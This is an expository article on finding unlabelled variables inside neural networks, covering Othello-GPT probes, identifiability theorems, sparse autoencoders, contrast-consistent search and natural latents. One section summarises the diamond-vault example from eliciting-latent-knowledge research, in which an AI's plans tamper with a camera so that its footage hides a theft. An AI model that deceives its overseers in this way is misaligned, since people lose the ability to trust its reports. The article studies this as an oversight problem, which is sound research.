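# Discovering Unanticipated World-State Variables in Neural Networks Without Predefined Probe Targets

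## Why decoding an Othello board was the easy case

A neural network trained to predict something, such as the next word of a text or the next move of a game, often learns to represent facts about the situation behind its data. Interpretability researchers try to read these facts from the network's internal numbers. They often start with a property they suspect the network tracks, gather labelled examples of it, and look for a trace of it inside the network. It is harder to find variables that nobody has thought to look for.

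A well-known success of the list method was decoding the board from a small network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers knew which variables they wanted, could label them perfectly, and could check their answer against the rules of the game. Their first description of what the network encodes was still inaccurate, in a way that matters for everything harder than Othello.

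### Activations, features and probes

A network turns its input into numbers and transforms them in stages called layers. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words, or in this case moves). At every layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the sequence. In the Othello network, this list has 512 entries. Each layer computes something from the activation at a position and adds the result back, so a running total, called the residual stream, passes from the first layer to the last.

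A list of 512 numbers is also a point in a 512-dimensional space. Much interpretability work is based on the hypothesis that meaningful properties correspond to directions in that space, so that an activation far along a particular direction indicates that the corresponding property holds. A feature is a direction or unit that some method proposes as one meaningful variable. A world-state variable is a property of the situation the data describe, such as whether a particular square is occupied. The task is to find out which features, if any, represent which world-state variables.

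The usual tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one chosen variable from activations. For a square with three possible contents, the probe is a table W of three rows, each with 512 weights. Multiplying the activation x by W gives three scores, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wx)

The researcher fits W on examples with known answers and tests it on held-out examples. A linear probe can only add up weighted entries, so it does little computing itself, and a high score suggests that the network had already computed the answer. A nonlinear probe replaces W with a small network. It can read more complex encodings, but it may also compute part of the answer that the researcher credits to the model.

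### A board inside a list of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Black and White take turns placing discs, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. Because one move can flip discs far across the board, a list of moves determines the position but doesn't show it directly.

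In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal play. Each game was a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of 60, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four centre squares start filled). The input included no description of the board, the two colours or the rules. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves, and so without a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

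They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. They chose this target partly because a program can easily compute exact labels from the moves. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29% they had on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer brought the error down to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the random network. The trained network seemed to represent the board nonlinearly.

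An accurate probe shows that information is present, but not whether the network uses it. To test this, Li and colleagues picked one square, such as E6 with a white disc on it, and held the probe fixed while they adjusted the activation step by step until the probe classified the disc as black. Later layers partly restored the original board, so the team repeated the edit at each layer up to the last. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that legal play can never reach, reducing errors from 2.59 to 0.06, and there the network could not have relied on positions from its training games.

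### Mine and yours

At this point the evidence favoured a nonlinear code for whether each square was black, white or empty. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says he was suspicious of this because he thought anyone who really understands a network's internals should be able to manipulate them with simpler tools. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the probe was computing the colours from an underlying linear code, while Martin Wattenberg, one of the original team, thought the representation really was nonlinear.

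The clue came from individual neurons, some of which fired on every other move. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to respond to "D1 white and E2 black" on odd-numbered moves and to "D1 black and E2 white" on even-numbered ones. This pattern is simpler to describe by player than by colour. Black plays on odd moves and White on even moves, so in both cases the neuron responds to an opponent's disc at D1 and the current player's own disc at E2. The network encodes each square as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of whoever moves next.

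The linear probes failed because whether a disc is black depends on the product of two variables. For an occupied square, let v be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when v × t = +1. A linear probe can read v and t separately, but it can only combine them in a weighted sum, and no weighted sum reproduces their product. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda speculates that the original nonlinear probes did so.

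Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes for both the old and new labels on the same network. Accuracy reached 99.6% for mine, yours and empty, but never rose above 75% for black, white and empty. The new labels also made editing easier. To turn one of the opponent's discs into a friendly one, they added a single vector, the "mine" direction for that square, to the residual stream at each layer. This kind of edit, called steering, left 0.10 errors per case, about the same as the original study's more elaborate procedure. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own Othello network and found nearly the same accuracies, about 75% and 99.5%. They point out that the rules for legal moves don't refer to black or white, so a player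 needs to know only which discs are friendly.

Even the 75% accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measured how accurately one could guess the board by knowing only who placed each disc and ignoring every flip. This guess was 80% accurate, while the linear black/white probe in the same comparison reached 74%. The linear mine/yours probe reached 99%, compared with 81% for the no-flips guess on mine/yours labels.

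The black/white account had already passed the two tests that researchers normally apply. Its nonlinear probe was more than 98% accurate, and edits based on it changed the moves as predicted. Both results were sound, but neither showed that the network used a different variable. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions".

### More variables on the same board

Nanda and colleagues later found that the network also linearly encodes which discs the latest move flipped. They had not expected this, because a transformer does not update a board move by move and has no obvious need to record changes. But subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such square cut errors from 1.69 to 0.49 per case, so the network does seem to use it. They also found that late in the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. Something other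 than the full board must therefore be producing those moves. They guessed at properties such as "surrounded by my discs" but did not establish which, if any, are responsible.

The mine/yours probes treat the board as 64 × 3 = 192 unrelated directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaces these probes with one that uses a vector for each square, a vector for each of the three possible contents, and a matrix, computed from the activation, that binds squares to contents. The new probe matches the earlier probes' 99% accuracy with just over half as many parameters. Lee et al. recovered the 192 directions from its weights and suggest that the directions may be projections of a more structured representation.

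*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) looks at rules instead of positions. Linear probes on Othello-GPT can distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule an illegal move breaks, whether by playing on an occupied square, trapping no opposing discs, or moving out of turn. The paper also tests a detector that needs no labels and measures how much the activation changes from one move to the next. It scored a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This signal is weak, and it doesn't show which rule the move broke.

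A network may also encode less information than the researcher's variable contains. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model trained to predict Othello moves and then further trained to output the true board. Its boards were often wrong but still accurate enough to give the right set of legal moves. The natural variable for such a model may be something like "positions that allow the same next moves", which Othello players have no word for.

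Apart from the step-length detector, these studies relied on a person who knew Othello, thought of a property or structure to test, and had a program to supply the answers.

### When nobody can write the labels

Without a person to name the variables and a program to label them, probing has nothing to start from. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probing "can only identify concepts that we were already looking for". Their review also gives reasons to expect that networks use other concepts. Some networks predict the structure of proteins from their sequence, which people cannot do unaided, so there is no human method from which to draw a list of targets. Networks can use unfamiliar methods even on easy tasks. A small transformer learned to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as on a clock, by using a Fourier transform,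 and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A model that forecasts the consequences of real decisions may depend on variables that have no name and no labelled examples.

Latent knowledge is information that a model has computed and uses for its predictions but does not report. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider the closely related problem of how to make a model report it. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by predicting what the camera will show after each possible plan and choosing a plan whose footage looks good. Some plans tamper with the camera, so the footage still shows the diamond after it is gone. To predict that footage correctly, the model must represent the tampering somewhere inside. One could train a second component, a reporter, to answer "is the diamond still there?" from the model's internals, but people can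 supply reliable answers only for break-ins simple enough for them to follow. A reporter that translates what the model has computed fits those answers perfectly, but so does one that predicts what a human would conclude from the video. The two reporters give different answers only on more sophisticated break-ins, for which nobody has labels.

A probe trained on the easy cases would inherit the same ambiguity. But a person can state the question in the vault problem, whereas discovering an unanticipated variable also requires finding the question. Christiano and colleagues touch on this when they consider a predictor whose internal variables differ from human ones and need translating. The mismatch in Othello was about as mild as a mismatch can be, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "mine" into "black". Even so, it was noticed only because someone happened to look at some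 blinking neurons.

### Four steps of discovery

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing the parts, and validating the descriptions. To find unanticipated variables, it helps to add a selection step. The four steps are then listing the candidate variables, naming them, selecting the ones that matter, and checking them.

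Nanda went through all four steps on a small scale to find "mine" and "yours". His candidates were the network's neurons. Candidates now more commonly come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large dictionary of features without labels. Naming required him to notice that two odd descriptions of neuron 1393 were equivalent to one simple description. Activation verbalizers, language models trained to describe an activation in words, are meant to replace that human insight. Selection took little effort because the network is small and does only one thing, so a neuron that turns on and off on alternate moves stands out. A large language model has far more candidates than anyone could read, and most are irrelevant to the question being studied.

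Checking the results was the easiest step. After each edit, the researchers could use the rules of Othello to work out exactly which moves the network should predict, even for positions that could never occur, and then count its errors. There are no comparable rules for working out what a model of epidemics or bank failures should forecast if the suspected variable had a different value.

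## What theory says can be recovered without labels

Without labels, a method must infer which variables produced a set of activations using only the statistics of those activations or of the data behind them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible without assumptions about the data and the model.

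Their theorem concerns latent variables, the unobserved quantities that generate the data. For a set of pictures, these might be the position, size and colour of an object. A representation is disentangled if changing one of these quantities changes only one of its entries. For any two or more independent latent variables z with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one functions f turn z into new variables f(z) that have exactly the same distribution, although every new variable depends on every old one. A generator built on f(z) can therefore produce the same data as a generator built on z. A method that uses only the data must give the same answer in both cases, so if it has found the variables of one generator, it has mixed together those of the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result holds even with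 infinite data.

### Two bell curves

The simplest example has two independent variables, z₁ and z₂, each with a standard bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many samples is a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Both new variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, they are also independent, so the cloud looks the same as before. If z₁ is an object's size and z₂ its brightness, then u₁ is a blend of the two, and a generator that takes u₁ and u₂ as inputs can rotate them back and draw the same pictures. No property of the pictures distinguishes the original axes from the rotated ones, or from axes at any other angle.

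The theorem also applies when the cloud of samples isn't round. If z₁ and z₂ are uniform, their samples fill a square, and a rotation would visibly tilt it. But f does not have to be a rotation. It can stretch each uniform variable into a bell curve, rotate the pair, and squeeze the results back into uniform variables. The samples then fill the original square again, with the two variables thoroughly mixed.

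Locatello and colleagues also ran experiments, training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with six methods designed to produce disentangled representations and 50 random seeds for each setting. The random seed and hyperparameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without the true labels. This second finding is more worrying for anyone hoping to discover unknown variables, because a method that only sometimes succeeds is of little use if nobody can tell which of its models to trust.

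### Assumptions that restore an answer

When data are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian variables, independent component analysis can recover those variables, though not their order or scale. Locatello and colleagues note that recovery is not guaranteed in general for nonlinear mixtures.

Most current work on language models assumes sparsity. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are each zero most of the time. Their samples then fall mainly on the two axes. If the axes were rotated, most of these points would need two nonzero coordinates instead of one, so a preference for few nonzero coordinates picks out the original axes.

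Dictionary learning extends this idea to many variables. It models each activation as x = Dz, where each column of the dictionary D is a feature direction and the code z has at most k nonzero entries. D can have many more columns than x has dimensions. If D is known, the code is unique whenever every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others. If two codes z and z′ gave the same activation, then D(z − z′) would be zero. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries and any 2k columns are independent, z must equal z′.

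When D is also unknown, the data must contain the features in enough different combinations. Activations with the same k active features all lie in one k-dimensional subspace, and k + 1 of them are normally enough to detect it. Two subspaces that share exactly one feature intersect in a line, which gives that feature's direction. So D is unique up to the order and scale of its columns if the codes are exactly sparse, there is no noise, and the data include at least k + 1 sufficiently varied examples of every combination of k features.

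Real activations are unlikely to meet these conditions. With a dictionary of 1,000 features and only three active at a time, there are about 166 million possible combinations of active features. More refined proofs require fewer combinations, but they still assume that each activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions. The proofs also describe the best possible dictionary, which training may not find.

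Correlations across time can distinguish the original pair of Gaussian variables from the rotated pair, even without sparsity. Suppose z₁ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one moment and the next, while z₂ changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. The covariance between u₁ now and u₂ a moment later is (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4, while the covariance between z₁ now and z₂ a moment later is zero. The original axes can therefore be found by looking for a pair of variables that are uncorrelated with each other across time. This works only if the two variables change at different speeds. If both correlations were 0.9, the covariance would be zero for the rotated pair too.

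A second environment helps in a similar way. Suppose z₁ has variance 4 there, while z₂ still has variance 1. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ becomes (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5, and only the original axes are uncorrelated in both environments. Intervening on one variable while leaving the other alone gives the same kind of evidence. These calculations all assume linear mixing, and nonlinear mixtures need stronger assumptions or more varied environments.

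Researchers studying a network have some of this extra evidence. In Othello-GPT, the neurons' on-off pattern from one move to the next led Nanda to the variables "mine" and "yours". Researchers can also intervene by editing activations, more freely than most scientists can intervene in what they observe. But a method trained only on shuffled, stored activations uses none of this evidence, and everything it finds depends on the assumptions built into it.

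### What a sparse autoencoder presupposes

For a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the assumptions are partly in its encoder, the component that decides which features are active. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that different encoders amount to different assumptions about how a network arranges its concepts. An SAE computes

z = g(Wᵀx + b) and x̂ = Dz + c

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, b and c are constant offsets, and g is a simple function that sets many entries of z to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², usually with a penalty λR(z) for using too many features. This resembles dictionary learning, except that the code must come from one pass through the encoder. The encoder therefore limits which codes are possible.

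The common ReLU design sets negative values to zero, so a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space and inactive on the other. The JumpReLU design raises the threshold but keeps the flat boundary. A feature in either design can represent only one concept if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others, and not otherwise. If a network distinguishes two concepts by the length of the activation rather than its direction, the shorter activations may lie inside a shell of longer ones, in which case no flat boundary can isolate them.

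The TopK design instead keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Whether a feature stays active therefore depends on the values of the other features, which makes the boundaries more flexible and lets the design separate concepts at different angles. But k is the same for every input, which implicitly assumes that all concepts occupy the same number of dimensions. Language models seem to violate this assumption. Hindupur and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model may represent truth along a single direction but the days of the week as a circle in a plane.

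The paper tested these predictions on artificial data, on activations from real models for controlled inputs, and on large natural datasets. SAEs failed to recover concepts whose geometry broke their assumptions. SpaDE, a new SAE design that allows for curved boundaries and for concepts of different dimensions, found some that the other SAEs had missed. A method recovers the right variables only if its built-in assumptions match the data, which the paper explicitly connects to Locatello's theorem. A variable's absence from an SAE's dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

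Even treating concepts as directions is a choice, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts with treating them as points. A dictionary of directions can capture the weekday circle with a group of directions that span the plane containing it. A dictionary of points instead has landmarks around the circle itself and reconstructs each activation as a weighted average of a few of them. A researcher reading the two dictionaries would see quite different lists of candidate variables for the same circle.

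### Searching for truth by consistency

One can assume something about the variable's meaning instead of assuming a geometry. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) did this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out whether a model internally represents a statement as true, even if its output contradicts this. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and expected few other features to obey such a rule.

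Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with yes-or-no questions. For each one it creates a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and records the model's activation for each half. It then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" halves, and likewise for "No", so that the probe won't simply detect which word comes last. Finally, it trains a linear probe p, with outputs squeezed between 0 and 1, to minimise the average of

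L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the probabilities of the two halves add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes one of the two probabilities toward zero. The formula uses no labels. Swapping "true" and "false" gives the same loss, so the formula doesn't determine which is which, and Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe using whichever reading was more accurate.

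Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias toward particular answers, gave 67.2%, and probes trained on labels reached 83.7%. Filling the prompts with wrong answers lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so CCS seemed to rely on something that the misleading prompts had not changed.

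### Bananas, sheds and Alice

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the CCS loss has no special connection to truth. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, with values 1 and 0. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a consistency loss of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible CCS loss, although its output gives only the value of h.

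A second theorem applies to any probe, including an imperfect one. Wherever the probe's answer differs from h's, one can replace each probability in the pair with one minus itself. This only changes the sign of p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1, so its square stays the same. The confidence loss is also unchanged if it is corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike. Therefore, for any chosen property, every probe has a counterpart with the same loss that reports that property.

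These proofs show that such probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, including one in which they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked whether a film review was positive. On Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, the accuracy of CCS at judging the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of its runs instead identified the random word perfectly. Two simpler methods also tracked the word: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, and a standard clustering algorithm.

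The CCS probe in the proof detects whether the word is "Banana" and the label "positive", or the word is "Shed" and the label "negative". A probe for "Banana" alone would violate consistency, because both halves of a pair end in the same random word and would get equal probabilities. The combination is a product of two variables, like the one that turned "mine" into "black" in Othello. A linear probe can read it only if the network has already computed it.

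In a more realistic test, the prompt gave a character called Alice a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test, Alice never gave an opinion on the question, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS runs predicted her wrong answer for companies while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and clustering were mostly unaffected. Farquhar and colleagues don't conclude that the probes had found a representation of Alice's beliefs. When the prompt stated Alice's opinion, a probe that checked whether two words in the prompt matched would have given the same results.

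CCS and PCA also gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict, although PCA uses no rule of logic. The contrast pairs may therefore explain most of CCS's success, because they make truth one of the main differences left in the data, where nearly any method will find it.

### Can better methods rescue the search?

Several replies have tried to remove the distracting feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, so that differences between groups, such as banana versus shed, no longer dominate. This can remove a prominent distraction, but it gives no reason to expect that the next most prominent feature will be truth.

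Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately. On five datasets where ordinary CCS worked well, the confidence loss alone gave accuracies of 81% to 100%. The consistency loss alone gave 60% to 70%, and accuracy stayed low when they blocked the trivial 0.5 solution by other means. The confidence loss favored directions of high variance, which PCA also looks for. They propose searching for directions in which the two halves of a pair cancel out relative to how much the activations vary. This is a standard matrix problem with an exact solution, so the answer no longer depends on the random start. The method also shows when a dataset contains more than one contrasting feature, though a person still has to decide what each one means.

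Balanced data may be another hidden form of supervision, because a researcher can't check the balance without labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* notes that the original CCS experiments all used balanced sets of true and false answers, and shows that the method can fail without this balance. If every "Yes" in the data is true, subtracting the average "Yes" activation may also remove the information about truth.

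The broadest test so far is by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested whether methods could still identify correct solutions to maths problems after an irrelevant feature was added. Saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. On a set of political statements, almost every method sorted by political leaning even when the prompt was about factual accuracy. Imbalanced training data had a less predictable effect. CCS and PCA did about as well or better when trained only on wrong solutions, but significantly worse when trained only on right ones. Combining many probes, or adding labels from easier tasks, helped in some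 cases but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the answers.

Burns had hoped that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list and check them. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because representing the beliefs of many people and groups is useful for modelling internet text, and each set of beliefs is roughly consistent. The same experiments are less discouraging for someone looking for unknown variables, because the methods did find real features that nobody had labelled. However, the methods could not identify which feature represented truth, and they tended to return the most prominent one, while an important variable in a forecasting model may be only weakly represented.

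### Variables that any learner would need

More hopeful theoretical work examines whether some variables are so useful that different learners will end up with them anyway. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses.

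Their answer is a natural latent, a variable that meets two conditions. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the variable is known. Redundancy means that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out the variable's value. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, a measurement of any sizeable region gives the temperature of the whole, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of molecules in one region gives almost no information about a distant one.

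The central theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. With two parts, X₁ and X₂, a redundant variable R can be computed from either one, so R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). If M is a mediating variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). They are also always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. R therefore has a single value for each value of M, which makes it a function of M. So if Alice's variable is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, Alice's is a function of Bob's.

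Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition is sufficient. Bob can use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ trivially accounts for its own link to X₂, or he can use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's variable must be a function of whichever he picks, so it must satisfy redundancy.

The theorem allows for small errors. In a worked example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the two batches are independent. The more common side is almost always the same in both, and after seeing one batch, the uncertainty about the more common side in the other averages 0.058 bits. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

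Natural latents are useful for interpretability because a network satisfying mediation would have to contain any that exist, whether or not a person had thought of them. But they don't always exist. For example, the Othello board isn't a natural latent if the two parts are the moves so far and the moves to come. In random legal play, past and future moves are independent given the board and the player to move, so mediation holds, but redundancy fails because the last few moves of a game can't reveal the contents of all 64 squares. This fits the finding that a model can predict legal moves well from an inaccurate board.

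The theorem also requires both learners to make the same predictions, agree on how to divide the world into parts, and use latent variables that fully explain the link between those parts. A model that forecasts better than people fails the first requirement wherever its predictions differ from theirs, and these are the cases where an unknown variable would be most interesting. A natural latent is also unique only up to relabelling. If size and brightness together form a natural latent, so do their rotated versions u₁ and u₂. The theorem therefore guarantees that the information is present without specifying the direction in which to look for it.

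### A perfect fit with an empty variable

One might try to sidestep the search by giving a model a dedicated latent variable and training it to use that variable. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, show how this can fail. They wanted to expose the strategy a language model uses on a problem, such as induction or contradiction in a proof. They split the model into a router r, which chooses a latent strategy z for a problem x, and a generator g, which writes the response y:

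p(y|x) = ∫ r(z|x) g(y|x, z) dz

The standard way to train such a model uses a helper network that guesses z from the problem and the finished response. The objective rewards a good fit to the responses and penalises the helper for any mismatch with the strategies implied by the router and generator. If the generator ignores z and writes exactly what the original model would have written, the fit is perfect. The response then contains no information about z, so the helper can copy the router and incur no penalty. This solution gets the best possible score even though z has no effect on the response. Training also starts near this solution, because it starts from the original model.

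In their experiments, standard training did move toward this solution. The match to the original model's responses improved while z remained poorly aligned with the true strategies. Probes could read the strategy from the network's activations before this training began, so the information was already there. Descriptions of activations in words can have a related problem. A natural language autoencoder scores a description by how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it, which doesn't directly check whether the description is true.

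Altabaa and Lafferty's remedy gives more weight to the points in a response where the original model is unsure what comes next, on the theory that the model commits to a strategy there. On algorithmic tasks with known strategies, the resulting latent variable matched those strategies and kept its meaning across problems. Training did not use the strategy labels, but Altabaa and Lafferty needed them to check that the method had worked.

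## Sparse dictionaries tested on games with a known board

Researchers can use Othello to test label-free discovery on a network whose variables they already know. They can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the network's activations without using the board, then check the resulting features against the board. The best SAEs recover about half of the board by one measure and nearly all of it by another.

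### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs are a response to superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than their activations have dimensions. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Cao and colleagues note that two random directions in Othello-GPT's activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.035 in absolute value, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means parallel. If only a few features are active at a time, they barely interfere with each other, so a network could use thousands of overlapping directions. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things, which makes it harder for researchers to interpret.

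An SAE tries to undo this by giving each feature its own entry in a much longer list z. In the encoder, z = g(Wᵀx + b), each column of W is a pattern to match against the activation, and the offset b determines how strong the match must be before the feature switches on. The decoder, x̂ = Dz + c, then adds up the feature directions in the amounts that z specifies. In the standard ReLU design, training minimises

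L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The second term, called an L1 penalty, adds λ to the loss for every unit of feature activity, so a feature is worth activating only if it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the penalty. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making z smaller and the directions longer. Nothing in the formula refers to a board. After training, the researcher looks at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and tries to work out what they have in common.

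The L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate how strongly features are active. If a single feature with true strength s explains an activation, the loss (s − z)² + λz is smallest when the SAE's estimate z is s − λ/2, which is too low by λ/2. The TopK design avoids this by fixing the number of active features instead of penalising their activity. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found that fixing the number made the features much harder to interpret, because a simple opening position had to activate as many features as a complicated middlegame position.

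### Nine features out of 180

Robert Aizi, whom some papers cite as Robert Huben, ran an early version of the board test in 2024. Aizi trained a new Othello network of the same size as the original, then trained a linear probe for each of the 192 combinations of a square and its contents (mine, yours or empty). Aizi counted a probe as accurate if its AUROC was above 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. All the probes passed except the 12 for the four centre squares, which left 180 board features for an SAE to find.

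The SAE had 1,024 features and used activations from layer 6. It found nine of the 180. All nine indicated whether a particular square was empty, which is easy to work out because a square outside the centre is empty until its move appears in the list. The best feature for disc ownership had an AUROC of 0.86 and was for a corner, where discs never flip. Away from the corners, where the network has to keep track of flips, the highest AUROC for an occupied square was 0.83.

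Aizi then trained the SAE ten times from different random starts. The accurate features kept appearing on the same squares, mainly those around the centre and the corners, so the poor result was not just an unlucky run.

Some of the other features had a clear meaning. One was strongly active when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs, and more weakly active when E2 to E6 did. A line of five white discs was not among the 180 targets, so this feature did not count toward the score.

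Other researchers suspected that the SAE needed 10 to 100 times more training data and was handicapped by using the same weights for its encoder and decoder. They also objected that the game network was weak, with an error rate of 5% on legal moves compared with 0.01% for the original. Its probes misclassified 10% of squares, compared with less than 1% for probes on well-trained networks. A more fundamental objection was that a successful probe doesn't show that the network has a separate unit of representation for each square, so there might be no such units for an SAE to find.

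Using separate encoder and decoder weights and moving to earlier layers raised the total from 9 to 33. The game network's weakness seems to have mattered less, since another group had independently trained SAEs on layer 6 of the original, far more accurate network, with several dictionary sizes and penalties, and reported very similar results.

A follow-up experiment with Aizi's code, using layer 3, compared ways of enforcing sparsity. The SAE trained without sparsity pressure had one accurate board feature, while the one with the usual L1 penalty had 29. The best SAE used a "leaky" version of TopK, which shrinks the smaller entries instead of deleting them, and had 45, but it still missed three-quarters of the list. One commenter pointed to a more encouraging study of Othello-GPT, *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues,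 2024). It seemed to have found every type of feature that researchers had probed for, though apparently it didn't measure what share of those features it found.

### Half the board or nearly all of it

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a benchmark in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*. They trained more than 500 SAEs on the original Othello network and the same number on a chess network with the same architecture. The chess network had learned from 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time.

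The benchmark uses yes-or-no properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", and two scores. Coverage measures how well single features match single properties. It relies on the F1 score, which combines precision (how often the property holds when the feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the property holds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

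For each property, the benchmark finds the feature with the highest F1. Coverage is the average of these best scores.

Board reconstruction allows features to work together. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues listed every feature that had at least 95% precision for some property. On another 1,000 games, they marked a property as present whenever any of its listed features was active, then computed the F1 of the resulting board. These were the best scores for piece positions:

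| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The low reconstruction scores on untrained networks show that the SAEs captured something the trained networks had learned, not just regularities in the move lists. The probes still did better, so the SAEs lost some of the information.

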